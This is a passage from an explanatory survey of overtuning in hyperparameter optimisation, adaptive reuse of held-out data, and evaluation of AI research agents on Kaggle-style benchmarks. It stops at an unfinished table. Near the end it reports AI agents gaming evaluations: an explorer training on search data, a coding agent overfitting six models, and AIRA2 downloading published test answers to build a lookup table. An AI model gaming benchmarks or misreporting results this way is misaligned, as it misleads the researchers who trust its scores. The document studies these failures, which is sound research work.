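Cawley and Talbot showed that a search can go too far, but not how often this happens in practice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, defined the problem and measured it in published search records. They follow a search's successive incumbents, which it picks by validation score:

overtuning = test error of the current incumbent − lowest test error of any incumbent so far

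relative overtuning = overtuning / (test error of the first setting − lowest test error of any incumbent so far)

Suppose a spam filter has a test error of 12% with its first settings. The search reaches an incumbent with 9% test error but ends on one with 10%, because the last one looked better on the validation data. Overtuning is 1 point, and relative overtuning is 1/3 because the search lost one of the three points it had gained. If it had ended at 12.5%, relative overtuning would be above 1, and the first settings would have been better.

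Overtuning is easy to confuse with two related quantities. The first is the selection gap, which Schneider and colleagues call test regret. If the search also tried a setting with a test error of 8.5% but never made it the incumbent, the final choice, at 10%, is 1.5 points worse than the best setting tried. The second is what they call meta-overfitting, the amount by which the final incumbent's validation error understates its test error. If its validation error was 8%, that amount is 2 points. Meta-overfitting doesn't affect which setting is chosen if it is the same for every setting.

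Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large studies that published both validation and test scores. All the runs used random search or a fixed grid, so no setting depended on earlier scores. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and another 10% lost less than a tenth of their progress. In about 10% of runs, relative overtuning was above 1, meaning the chosen setting was worse than the default or the first one tried.

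These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved the test score by at least 0.001, because the ratio becomes unstable when the improvement is close to zero. At least about 6% of all runs ended worse than they began. The true share is probably higher, because the excluded runs include any in which every later incumbent was worse than the first. The figure also depends on the mix of studies, since one had almost no overtuning while two others had severe overtuning in more than 15% of runs.

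To find out what made overtuning more likely, Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 runs from one of the studies. Each run tried 500 random settings on a dataset of 500 to 5,000 examples. Converting their coefficients to odds gives these figures (the last two rows come from a separate comparison of searches with 250 settings):

| Change | Odds of any overtuning multiplied by |
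|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one fixed split | 0.75 |
| Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of one fixed split | 0.62 |
| Neural network instead of a linear model | 3.3 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) instead of a linear model | 3.8 |
| CatBoost (a similar tree method) instead of a linear model | 5.0 |
| HEBO optimiser instead of random search | 1.09 |
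| SMAC3 optimiser instead of random search | 1.21 |

More data and repeated cross-validation reduce overtuning by making the scores less noisy. Tree methods were much more prone to overtuning than the linear model in this study, but in two of the other studies they were among the most robust, and neural networks did worse. Longer searches also raised the odds of overtuning, though the fitted curve levels off at around 380 settings.

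HEBO and SMAC3 use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses what to try next using a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings. Overtuning was slightly more common with them than with random search, but about a quarter smaller when it occurred. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the statistical model may smooth out some of the noise. HEBO also found settings with slightly better test scores than random search did, while SMAC3's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

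Choosing the final setting on a separate selection set, an obvious remedy, made the final models worse in a 2018 thesis by Lévesque, who tuned classifiers on 118 datasets. The selection set left less data for the search. Schneider and colleagues, who cite the thesis, found that stopping the search early helped only a little, perhaps because it can also prevent the search from finding better settings.

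### Reshuffling the data splits

Nagler, Schneider and colleagues found in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) that drawing a new random split of the data for each setting often gives a better final model than the normal practice of testing every setting on the same split. This is surprising because noise that all candidates share does not change their order.

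Similar settings tend to score too high or too low together on a given split. Suppose 50 settings are all nearly as good as the best one. If every setting is evaluated on the same split, an unlucky split can put all 50 below a group of mediocre settings that happen to score well on it. If each setting gets its own split, some of the 50 will almost certainly draw a lucky one and come out near the top. Nagler and colleagues describe this as hedging. The drawback is that every mediocre setting also gets its own chance at a lucky split.

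Their theory gives an upper limit on how far the chosen setting is expected to fall short of the best:

expected shortfall ≤ σ√d × (8 + B − A)

Here σ measures the noise and d is the number of hyperparameters. B reflects the chance that a bad setting wins by luck, and A the chance that a good one does. Reshuffling raises both, so it helps only if A rises more. This can happen when many settings are nearly as good as the best and the noise is large and differs between regions of the menu. If the noise is almost the same for every setting, a fixed split already gives nearly the right order and reshuffling spoils it. (Nagler and colleagues caution that the constants come from a worst-case analysis and have little practical meaning.)

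The effect of reshuffling also depends on how the search tests each setting. With a single split that holds out 20% of the data, reshuffling cuts the correlation between two settings' errors to a fifth of what it was. Reshuffling barely changes the correlation under cross-validation, because every example serves as test data once regardless of the split.

Nagler and colleagues tested this with four learning algorithms on ten datasets. When they scored models by ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, a reshuffled single split produced final models about as good as those from five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs. Reshuffling helped both Bayesian optimisers and random search. But it rarely helped when the score was log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and on small datasets it usually made results worse.

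In Schneider and colleagues' reanalysis of these runs, reshuffling with a single split and ROC AUC as the metric reduced the odds of overtuning by 23% and the selection gap by 0.0057. But it also widened the gap between the winner's validation and test scores by 0.055, almost ten times as much. Reshuffling improved the choice but made the winner's validation score a much worse estimate of its quality, so anyone who reshuffles needs fresh data to report a result.

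### From fixed menus to agents that write code

The small gains from architecture search depended on the search space. Experts had designed the DARTS space so well that the worst of 214 random architectures still scored 96.18%, and the space excluded the training recipe, which was worth over 3 points. An agent that can edit the whole training script can also change the recipe, so the weak results of architecture search are no reason to expect that such an agent will barely beat random selection.

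Some of the remedies also needed a fixed set of options. A program can sample a random architecture by picking one of eight operations for each connection, but nobody can sample evenly from all possible edits to a script. The nearest substitute is probably to have the same language model propose the same number of changes without seeing any scores. NAS-Bench-101 computed the results for all its architectures in advance, which nobody can do for every possible script.

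The benefits of reshuffling may only partly carry over to automated research loops. Nagler and colleagues' theory assumes a fixed, finite list of settings, but a research loop often builds each candidate on the last winner. If reshuffling increases the part of the winner's stored score that is due to luck, later improvements will be less likely to beat that score. If the agent can read its validation files, the loop may also need a fixed split that the agent cannot see.

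The problem of noisy scores also applies to agents, and may be worse for them. Cawley and Talbot's flexible classifier overfitted with one extra setting per feature, while an agent that edits code has no fixed limit on what it can adjust. Overtuning can still be measured without a fixed set of options, because its definition requires only a list of incumbents and a test score for each. Measuring it in Karpathy's two-day run would mean scoring the 20 or so kept versions on text the loop had never used, without rerunning the 700 experiments.

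Unreported tuning can also occur without a predefined set of options. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, note that people often try several ways of preparing their data, such as different treatments of missing values, without realising that this is also tuning. They then leave it out of their reports and overstate performance. An agent makes such choices as ordinary edits to the code. If the loop logs every run, the count of candidates will include these choices, but not whatever the researcher tried by hand before starting the loop.

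Working out which change produced a gain may be harder with agents, because one edit can change the architecture, the training recipe and the data preparation together. A loop could run ablations automatically by removing each part of a successful edit and testing the rest. If the gain is small, each test would need several seeds, and the ablations could take more compute than finding the improvement did.

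## Reusing one held-out set over many rounds

The estimates of the winner's curse so far assume that no candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, as in the random searches that Schneider and colleagues reanalysed. Research loops break this assumption because they use earlier scores on the search set to choose new candidates. This adaptive reuse can in theory do much more damage than testing the same number of candidates from a list written in advance. The damage is usually far smaller than the theory allows, and researchers have several explanations.

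### Fixed lists and adaptive searches

Suppose a loop scores k candidates on the same n items, and each item counts as right or wrong. If someone fixed all k candidates before seeing any scores, then

probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from this bound. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 4,000 items, a single candidate's score is then within 2.1 points of its accuracy on unlimited fresh data, with 95% confidence. For a list of 1,000 candidates, all the scores are within 3.6 points, and for a million candidates, within 4.7. The margin grows as √(log k / n), so a much longer list widens it only slightly.

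An adaptive searcher can do far worse. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition, where entrants submit predicted labels and get back a score. The attacker needs no model and no training data:

1. Submit k lists of yes/no labels, with a coin flip deciding each label.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

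With 4,000 items, the scores of random lists have a standard deviation of 0.79 points. If the attacker submits 1,000 lists and keeps those that score at least 50%, about 500 remain, with an average score of 50.63%. Each kept list therefore has a 50.63% chance of being right on any one item. Taking the majority vote of the 500 lists on each item produces a final list that scores about 61% on these items but would score about 50% on any others.

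The table compares this with reporting the best of the random lists. All the true accuracies are 50%, so the figures show how much each method overstates accuracy, in percentage points.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of the kept lists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 11.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 31.4 |

Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, but that one adaptive step changes the growth from √(log k / n) to roughly √(k / n). The final list depends on which of the k lists passed, and there are 2^k possible patterns of passing and failing, so the attacker has in effect chosen from 2^k lists. Replacing k with 2^k in √(log k / n) gives √(k / n), up to a constant. The growth therefore depends on how many different candidates the scores could have led to, which can be far more than the number tested.

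Rounding the scores slightly does not prevent this. The attack still works if every score is off by up to 1/√n, about 1.6 points here. Kaggle, the largest competition platform, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which changes them by far less than that.

### The reusable holdout

An analyst who tries to be careful can also overfit this way. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept a feature only if its correlation with the label had the same direction in both sets and exceeded one standard deviation in each. A classifier combining 500 of these features scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could beat 50% on new data. Each check on the held-out data revealed a little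 about its labels, and the classifier combined that information across features.

Dwork and colleagues propose a method called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out set. For each candidate, it does the following:

1. Compute the candidate's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold (4 points in their experiment) plus some random noise, return the training score.
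3. If they differ by more, return the held-out score with random noise added, and take one unit from a budget set at the start.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The analyst learns only that the training score was about right if the scores agree, but a disagreement reveals more about the held-out data and uses up some of the budget. Adding noise is a method from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. Here the noise limits how much any single held-out example can affect an answer, which makes it hard to tune a candidate to particular examples. On the random data, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the features a weak real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

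Adding noise helps even without the threshold. The same team's earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), gives an efficient method whose held-out set needs to grow only with the square root of the number of questions. It also explains that no efficient method can do much better if the analyst may ask anything. Thresholdout avoids that limit because only questions on which the analyst has overfitted count toward its quota. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted questions grows more slowly than the square of that size.

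The guarantee is too weak to use directly. With the constants in the theorem, answering 100 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take about 5.5 million held-out examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and say the values in the proof are not meant to be applied directly.

Thresholdout is also awkward to use in modern machine learning. Large neural networks often score much better on their training data than on new data, so nearly every candidate would use up some of the budget. But the theorem allows any other estimate in place of the training score. A loop could search freely on its search set, submit the scores from that set as the estimates, and use Thresholdout to protect a second held-out set.

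The same paper describes a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes/no questions about the held-out data, such as whether a model has overfitted. It stops after m questions or B "yes" answers. If "yes" is rare, there are at most about m^B possible sequences of answers, instead of the 2^m that an attacker could exploit.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt apply this idea to leaderboards. Their method, the Ladder, uses a step size, here one point, and stores the best published score:

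1. Score the new candidate on the held-out set.
2. If it beats the stored score by more than one point, round its score to the nearest point, store it and publish it.
3. Otherwise, publish the old stored score again.

Suppose the stored score is 90%. Candidates that score 70% and 90.8% both get the reply 90%, while one that scores 91.3% gets the reply 91%. The stored score can rise by a full point at most 100 times, so a short list of when it rose and to what level describes everything the searcher has learned. With a suitable step size, the error in the best published score is at most of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error of lower order than √(log k / n), even when the candidates are fixed in advance. They do not close the gap between the two bounds.

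The Ladder avoids the limits on answering arbitrary questions because it gives an accurate score only for the best candidate so far. It withholds the scores of candidates that fail to beat it, and the majority-vote attack needs those scores. A more practical version sets the step size automatically. It compares the new candidate with the stored one item by item and requires the improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference. This corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15, which Blum and Hardt treat as a rule of thumb because it doesn't correct for repeated testing.

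They adapted the attack to this version by keeping only the random lists that set a new record. The resulting score was overstated by no more than the best of k random lists would be by chance. As in a keep-if-better loop, useless candidates set few records, so the attacker has few lists to combine. They also reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. That shows the method does little harm in an ordinary contest, but this one had almost no overfitting to prevent.

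Two later papers found limits to the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that entrants can severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard when the held-out set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one searcher has M accounts, the number of examples needed to keep the error below ε grows as M/ε³. Ten agents that share their findings but each have their own Ladder would resemble one searcher with ten accounts, so they would need about ten times as much data as a single agent for the same accuracy.

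Autoresearch's keep-if-better rule looks like a Ladder with a step size of zero, but the Ladder's guarantee does not cover it because the agent sees every score, including those of rejected changes.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Researchers had been tuning models on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for both. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers mostly tuned on its validation images, so the new set copied those.) They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested models from a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They split the change in error into three parts:

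old error − new error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the accuracy lost because models were tuned on the old images, and the distribution gap is the accuracy lost because the new images differ in kind. Sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point, so it cannot explain the drop. If tuning were the cause, later models should have lost more, since they followed more years of tuning. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, so the drop shrank as accuracy rose.

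A slope above 1 mostly reflects the ceiling at 100%, which limits how far apart good models can score on an easy test, rather than greater robustness in later models. Recht and colleagues got a better fit by converting each accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. On this scale, 98.4% becomes 2.14 and 95.5% becomes 1.70. The seven CIFAR-10 models in their main table, with accuracies from 85.6% to 98.4%, all lost between 0.42 and 0.47. Models from near the end of the decade of tuning lost about as much as methods from before it. The ImageNet models lost between 0.31 and 0.36. The most accurate one lost the most, but the difference is small enough to be mostly noise.

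The new images were probably harder to classify. Recht and colleagues made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how readily human annotators had matched each photograph to its class. Average model accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for one of them and 2.1 points higher for another. Their evidence can't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by about the same amount. Testing for that would require new images from exactly the same distribution as the original test set.

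Kaggle contests come close to such a test. The platform randomly splits each test set in two, shows entrants their score on one part during the contest (the public score), and uses the other part once, for the final ranking (the private score). *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests. In all but one of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the public and private scores lay close to a line with slope 1. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gaps were typically about a percentage point or less. In this group, public scores were about a point higher than private scores in one of the largest contests, which had over 24,000 submissions, and about a point lower in another.

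They did find some signs of adaptation. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Improbably large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. But on test sets with over 100,000 items, even a gap too small to matter can be improbable.

Most of the clear exceptions had unusual data. One contest used only 90 public test items. Another used about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people, and its organisers did not split the recordings fully at random. In a contest to detect Higgs bosons, the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score. This is only one case,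 but the team's method was closer to an automated loop than most human entries are.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, review the explanations for why reuse does so little harm:

- **Similar models.** Mania and colleagues showed that reuse does less damage when models make similar predictions, because fewer distinct candidates are then competing. Suppose two spam filters are both right on 90% of emails. If their mistakes were unrelated, the difference between their scores on 2,000 emails would have a standard deviation of 0.95 points. If only one of them is right on just 2% of emails, it falls to 0.32.
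- **Many classes.** Feldman and colleagues showed that a score reveals less about the labels when there are many possible labels. A wrong guess on a yes/no item gives away the answer, while a wrong guess on ImageNet leaves 999 classes.
- **Short descriptions.** Arora and Zhang argued that if a few words are enough to explain a successful model to an expert who has not seen the test results, then little information about the test set can have gone into it.

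Recht and colleagues add that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without knowing it if they react only to clear improvements. These explanations are compatible, and they are hard to tell apart in human researchers because nobody can erase what a researcher has learned from the test scores. A language model, however, can start again with no memory of earlier runs.

### Agents that rebuild a strategy from a short prompt

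Bertran and colleagues used this to test the short-description explanation directly. Their explorer was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, which ran a loop much like autoresearch for up to several hundred rounds. It saw its score on the search set after each round but could not read the search examples.

The eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene data, film-review sentiment, two kinds of image classification, image generation, language modelling and human preferences between chatbot replies. Seven had search sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and the language-modelling dataset had one of 5 million tokens. Each dataset also had a final test set of the same size, which was hidden from the agents. The explorer's scores on the search set and the final test set stayed close throughout on all eight datasets.

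Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent read its logs and compressed its strategy into a prompt of at most 64 tokens, and separately into one of at most 32. A third agent, the reproducer, then tried to rebuild the model from a prompt and the training data. It had no access to the explorer's code or the search set, and was told not to do any tuning. One 63-token prompt for CIFAR-10 listed the network's layers, the learning rate, the batch size and little else. If the rebuilt model matches the original, the prompt must contain everything the explorer learned from the search set that matters to performance.

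At 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints, and the total was the same at 64 tokens. The three failures at 32 tokens were two ImageNet checkpoints and one CIFAR-10 checkpoint. On the six datasets where Bertran and colleagues tried an empty prompt, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried information. In a separate test, they compressed a language-model recipe that contained about 30 non-standard choices. Performance held up at 16 tokens but collapsed at 8.

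The 5% margin is relative to the explorer's score and is too loose to prove much on some datasets. On film reviews, the best models reached about 94%, so a reproducer could pass with 89.6%, which is lower than the 91.1% the empty prompt gave. The census data have the same problem. Karpathy's overnight autoresearch session improved bits per byte by 2.8%, so this test could miss overfitting as large as that entire gain. For small gains, the close agreement between search and final test scores is the better evidence.

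A second experiment replaced the explorer's numerical score with a single bit, which told it only whether its latest model had beaten the best so far. This is a stricter version of the Ladder because it publishes no scores, though it also has no minimum step. On all eight datasets, with three runs each, the one-bit explorer did at least as well on the final test set as the explorer that saw full scores. The agents apparently gained little from knowing how large an improvement was.

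One-bit feedback also gives a simple guarantee. Fix a limit of T attempts and K improvements before the search starts. The explorer's jth best model can depend on the search set only through the timing of its improvements, and since the first attempt always counts as one, the number of possible timings is

N = (T − 1 choose j − 1)

Applying the fixed-list bound to all N possibilities gives

error ≤ √(ln(2NK / 0.05) / 2n)

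for all the improvements at once, with 95% confidence. With 50 attempts, up to 7 improvements and 5,000 items, the first model's score is accurate to within 2.4 points. The seventh could be any of about 14 million models, but its score is still accurate to within 4.7 points. A fixed list of 50 candidates would get 2.8 points, so adaptivity costs about two points here. A more precise version for right-or-wrong scores narrows the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification datasets. The actual gaps between the search and final test scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points, inside the margins every time.

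The guarantee weakens as the search gets longer. If a run like Karpathy's, which kept 20 of 700 changes, used one-bit feedback and an accuracy metric, 5,000 items would give a margin of about 9.8 points. Reducing that to one point would take about 480,000 items. Late gains in a loop are often well under a point, so even a one-point margin would be too wide to confirm them individually.

### When the explorer overfits

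If short prompts can convey only real improvements, gains from overfitting should disappear when the reproducer rebuilds the model. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer to maximise the search score at all costs and let it read the search examples and their labels. On some datasets, they also shrank the search set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. The agents soon began training on the search set. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the search score was more than 10% better than the final test score.

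The reproducer, working from 128-token prompts, fell more than 5% short at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64, a false-alarm rate of 9%. This test detected blatant cheating very well. But a reproducer without the search examples cannot copy a strategy of training on them, and the 10% threshold excluded smaller overfitting from the count. An agent that slowly tunes its settings to the quirks of a search set would be harder to catch, because the tuned settings might fit in the prompt.

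The mathematics covers less than the experiments suggest. In the one-bit runs, it bounds the error in the explorer's own scores. In the compression runs, it covers only the reproducer's model, and very loosely. Assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token prompt and 5,000 items is about 20 points, because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. Bertran and colleagues suggest that weighting prompts by their probability would give a tighter bound, but they do not yet have one. The experiments show that ordinary strategies fit into short prompts, but the claim that this is why they don't overfit is an interpretation of that observation.

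Both guarantees also assume that the language model has not memorised the search data. If it has, information can reach the candidate without passing through the prompt or the one-bit answers. As evidence against memorisation, Bertran and colleagues note that the explorer needed many rounds to find its best models and that the reproducer did worse when its prompt was too short. They add that data collected after the model's training would be a better test.

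A subtler form of this problem is that the model was trained on years of papers in which researchers chose methods by their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test scores. A short prompt can then retrieve a recipe already tuned on those images. Since the search and final test sets for these tasks are two halves of the same public images, the recipe would raise scores on both, and the gap between them would stay small. The synthetic gene data don't have this particular problem, and the compressed prompts passed at all four checkpoints there.

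### A search that overfitted six models

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated search that went wrong without being told to cheat. The paper studies computer-use agents, which carry out desktop tasks by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Full evaluations can cost thousands of dollars, so the researchers wanted a small set of tasks that would predict a model's score on the whole benchmark.

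Researchers gave a coding agent the results of six models on 107 tasks. The agent could change how its method picked 32 of the tasks and the formula that turned the results on those 32 into a predicted score. To validate a method, the researchers fitted it to five of the models and predicted the score of the sixth. They repeated this with each model left out in turn and averaged the errors. The agent tried 34 methods and saw only this average for each. The researchers then tested every method on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw.

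The validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00. A single model is a small final test, and the change of 0.1 means little, but an almost perfect validation score had brought no improvement on that model. The validation score was also implausibly good. An average error of 0.01 points over six models, with two kinds of score each, means that no prediction missed by more than about 0.2 points, even though one task out of 107 is worth 0.93 points.

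The most obvious difference from Bertran and colleagues' runs is the number of independent units. Their explorer had thousands of images or sentences to learn from in finding models that would work on new ones, whereas the coding agent had only six models to learn from in finding a method that would work on others. The 642 results for individual tasks do not make up for having so few models, just as thousands of brain recordings did not make up for having only seven people in the Kaggle contest. For six units and 34 candidates, the fixed-list formula gives a margin of 78 points, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee, and the formula assumes a fixed list, which the candidates were not.

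The size of the real improvements matters too. On the gene data, accuracy rose from about 57% to about 75%, while the sampling error on 20,000 examples was about 0.3 points. Nearly all of a gain that large must be real, and one bit of feedback is enough to detect it. The search over task-selection methods may have had little real improvement to find. If so, almost any fall in validation error would come from fitting the six models.

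The kind of access the coding agent had may also have contributed. Bertran and colleagues' explorer overfitted badly only when it could read the search examples. The coding agent could see the results of all six models and write any formula, including one that happened to suit those six.

A search set that is large enough early in a research loop can be too small later, when the gains shrink. Early changes may gain several points, which is easy to confirm on 5,000 items. Late gains may be as small as the 0.3% average in the AutoSOTA logs, while the sampling error of a 94% accuracy on 5,000 items is 0.34 points.

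## Evaluation noise in agents on Kaggle tasks

Kaggle contests are also the usual test for AI agents that do machine-learning work on their own. OpenAI's benchmark MLE-bench turns 75 past contests into tasks. An agent gets the contest description and the labelled training data, typically works for 24 hours, and submits predictions for test examples whose answers it cannot see. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its result would have placed high enough on the human leaderboard. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper about one such agent, calls MLE-bench the de facto evaluation protocol for the field.

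The agent gets no test scores while it works. It holds back some of the labelled data, scores its candidates on that, and submits the one that scores best. Researchers can later score every candidate on the test set to measure the selection gap, which is how much worse the submitted candidate scores than the best one the agent found.

### Submitting the wrong candidate

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) measured this gap for four agents on 22 of the easier tasks. In each agent, a language model wrote scripts that trained a model, estimated its quality by five-fold cross-validation and printed the score. The agents differed in which script they tried to improve next. Two greedy agents always worked on the script with the highest score. A third used Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to a weaker script in case changing it leads to a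 better one. The fourth kept a population of scripts and combined them.

The researchers then let the agents use test scores, which a real entrant would never have. Using them for both the search and the final choice raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9.4 percentage points for tree search, 12.4 for the population method, and 15 and 16.6 for the greedy agents. Using them only for the final choice still raised it by 9 to 13 points. This was the whole gain for tree search and the population method and over 60% of it for the greedy agents, which shows that the agents had usually found a better candidate but failed to recognise it.

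These figures overstate what a better selection rule could recover. Toledo and colleagues picked the candidate with the best test score and then used that same score to decide whether it won a medal, so the comparison is itself subject to the winner's curse. Medals add to the problem because a tiny difference in score can win or lose one. Their suggested remedy of submitting several candidates has the same bias. Submitting the top three by validation score raised performance by about 10%, but only the best of the three test scores counted.

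Longer searches improved the agents' results at first, then made them worse. Over 24 hours, the validation scores of AIDE, the older of the greedy agents, kept improving while its test results levelled off and dipped slightly. In runs extended to 90 hours, the tree-search agent improved until about hour 50 and then got worse. The newer greedy agent reached a medal rate of about 53%, 6 points above the best 24-hour result, before it also declined. Validation scores kept rising throughout, and Toledo and colleagues concluded that the agents were overfitting.

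### Hidden consistent evaluation

Several of the same researchers came to doubt that conclusion. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe a new agent from Meta with an evaluation method they call hidden consistent evaluation. It works like this:

1. Before the search, a program randomly splits the labelled data into 80% training data, a 10% search set and a 10% selection set. Every run on that task uses the same split.
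2. The agent sees the training data, but not the labels of the other two sets.
3. When the agent submits a candidate, a separate program runs and scores it. The agent sees only the score on the search set, which guides the search.
4. After the search ends, the program picks the candidate with the best score on the selection set.
5. That candidate's predictions go to the MLE-bench test, without any retraining on the 20% of data held back.

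A person has to prepare each task for this, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues think an agent could take over the job.

They tested AIRA2 with and without the protocol on 30 tasks of mixed difficulty, using eight GPUs and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Without it, the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, as in the earlier study. The main measure was percentile rank. If a contest has N entries and the agent would have placed in position R, then

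percentile rank = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

An agent in 101st place out of 1,001 would score 90. A rise from the 5th percentile to the 55th would change this score but not the medal count.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank with the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Percentile rank without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Medal rate with the protocol | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
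| Medal rate without it | 29.7% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Gold medal rate with the protocol | 20.0% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| Gold medal rate without it | 12.9% | 30.7% | 32.7% |

Without the protocol, the agents made no progress after the first day. Their drop from 56.8 to 56.3 is well within the standard errors of about 4 points. Agents using the protocol kept improving, even though they trained on a fifth less data. At 24 hours, gold medal rates differed by only 1.5 points, while percentile rank differed by 15. This would make sense if the protocol mostly prevents very bad choices, but the medal rates are too noisy to be sure.

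The advantage is large in both the paper's table and its text, but the figures differ. The table gives 15.0 percentile points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, while the text gives 13.0 and 18.4. The second version of the paper still contains both sets. Unequal weighting might explain the mismatch. The medal rates in the table fit 101 runs without the protocol and 90 with it, so some tasks probably had extra runs. Averaging by run would then give a different result from averaging by task.

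### Noise or overfitting

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that evaluation noise caused most of the problems that earlier work attributed to overfitting. To test this, they compared choosing the final candidate on the search set, which had guided the search, with choosing it on the selection set, which the search had not used. If the agents had adapted to the search set, choosing on it should have given worse results as the search went on. Instead, test performance kept rising, and the choice of set made little difference. With either set, the chosen candidate was about 4 percentile points below the best one found.

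The three-hour results support their argument. The protocol already made a difference of 16.5 points by then, about the same as after a day. Overfitting through repeated use of the same data should build up over many rounds, so a gap that large so early probably has another cause.

Ordinary noise does not fully explain the earlier results either. In the simple model of the winner's curse, a longer search raises the real gain along with the measured one, so performance should flatten out rather than fall. Faulty scores can make it fall. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found bugs in agents' evaluation code that produced perfect validation scores on any split of the data. If 1% of scripts have such a bug, the chance that a search has produced at least one is 63% after 100 scripts and 95% after 300. A greedy agent would then build on that script and eventually submit it, because no correctly computed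 score could beat it. Rerunning the script would not help, since the bug would produce the same perfect score.

"Noise" here covers several problems that the experiment does not separate. The protocol fixes the split, hides the labels, moves the scoring outside the agent and adds a selection set. The experiment tested only the selection set on its own, and adding it made little difference. Hiding the labels may have prevented real overfitting. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents overfitted badly when they could read the search examples and their labels, and agents in the earlier MLE-bench work could read all of their search examples and labels. The experiment is good evidence that AIRA2 did not overfit its hidden search set, but weaker evidence about what went wrong in systems without one.

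AIRA2 also had limited opportunity to overfit. On tasks that need heavy computation, an agent with one GPU can test roughly 1 to 20 candidates a day, so eight GPUs would test roughly 24 to 480 in three days. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

Hiding the test labels doesn't protect a benchmark if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11 of 20 tasks in another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, but when the researchers read its code, they found problems with five of the 11. In one, the agent had downloaded the published test answers and built a lookup table from them. This gave it a perfect score, which alone would not have shown whether the agent had looked up the answers or found an excellent method.

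### Selection gaps in newer coding agents

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured selection gaps for agents that can run code, read the errors and fix them in a single session. (A harness is the program around a language model that organises its work.) They compared five ways for one model, GLM 5.2, to use 24 hours on each of 29 MLE-bench tasks. The table gives the percentile rank of the candidate each method chose and of the best candidate it found.

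| Method | Chosen | Best found | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
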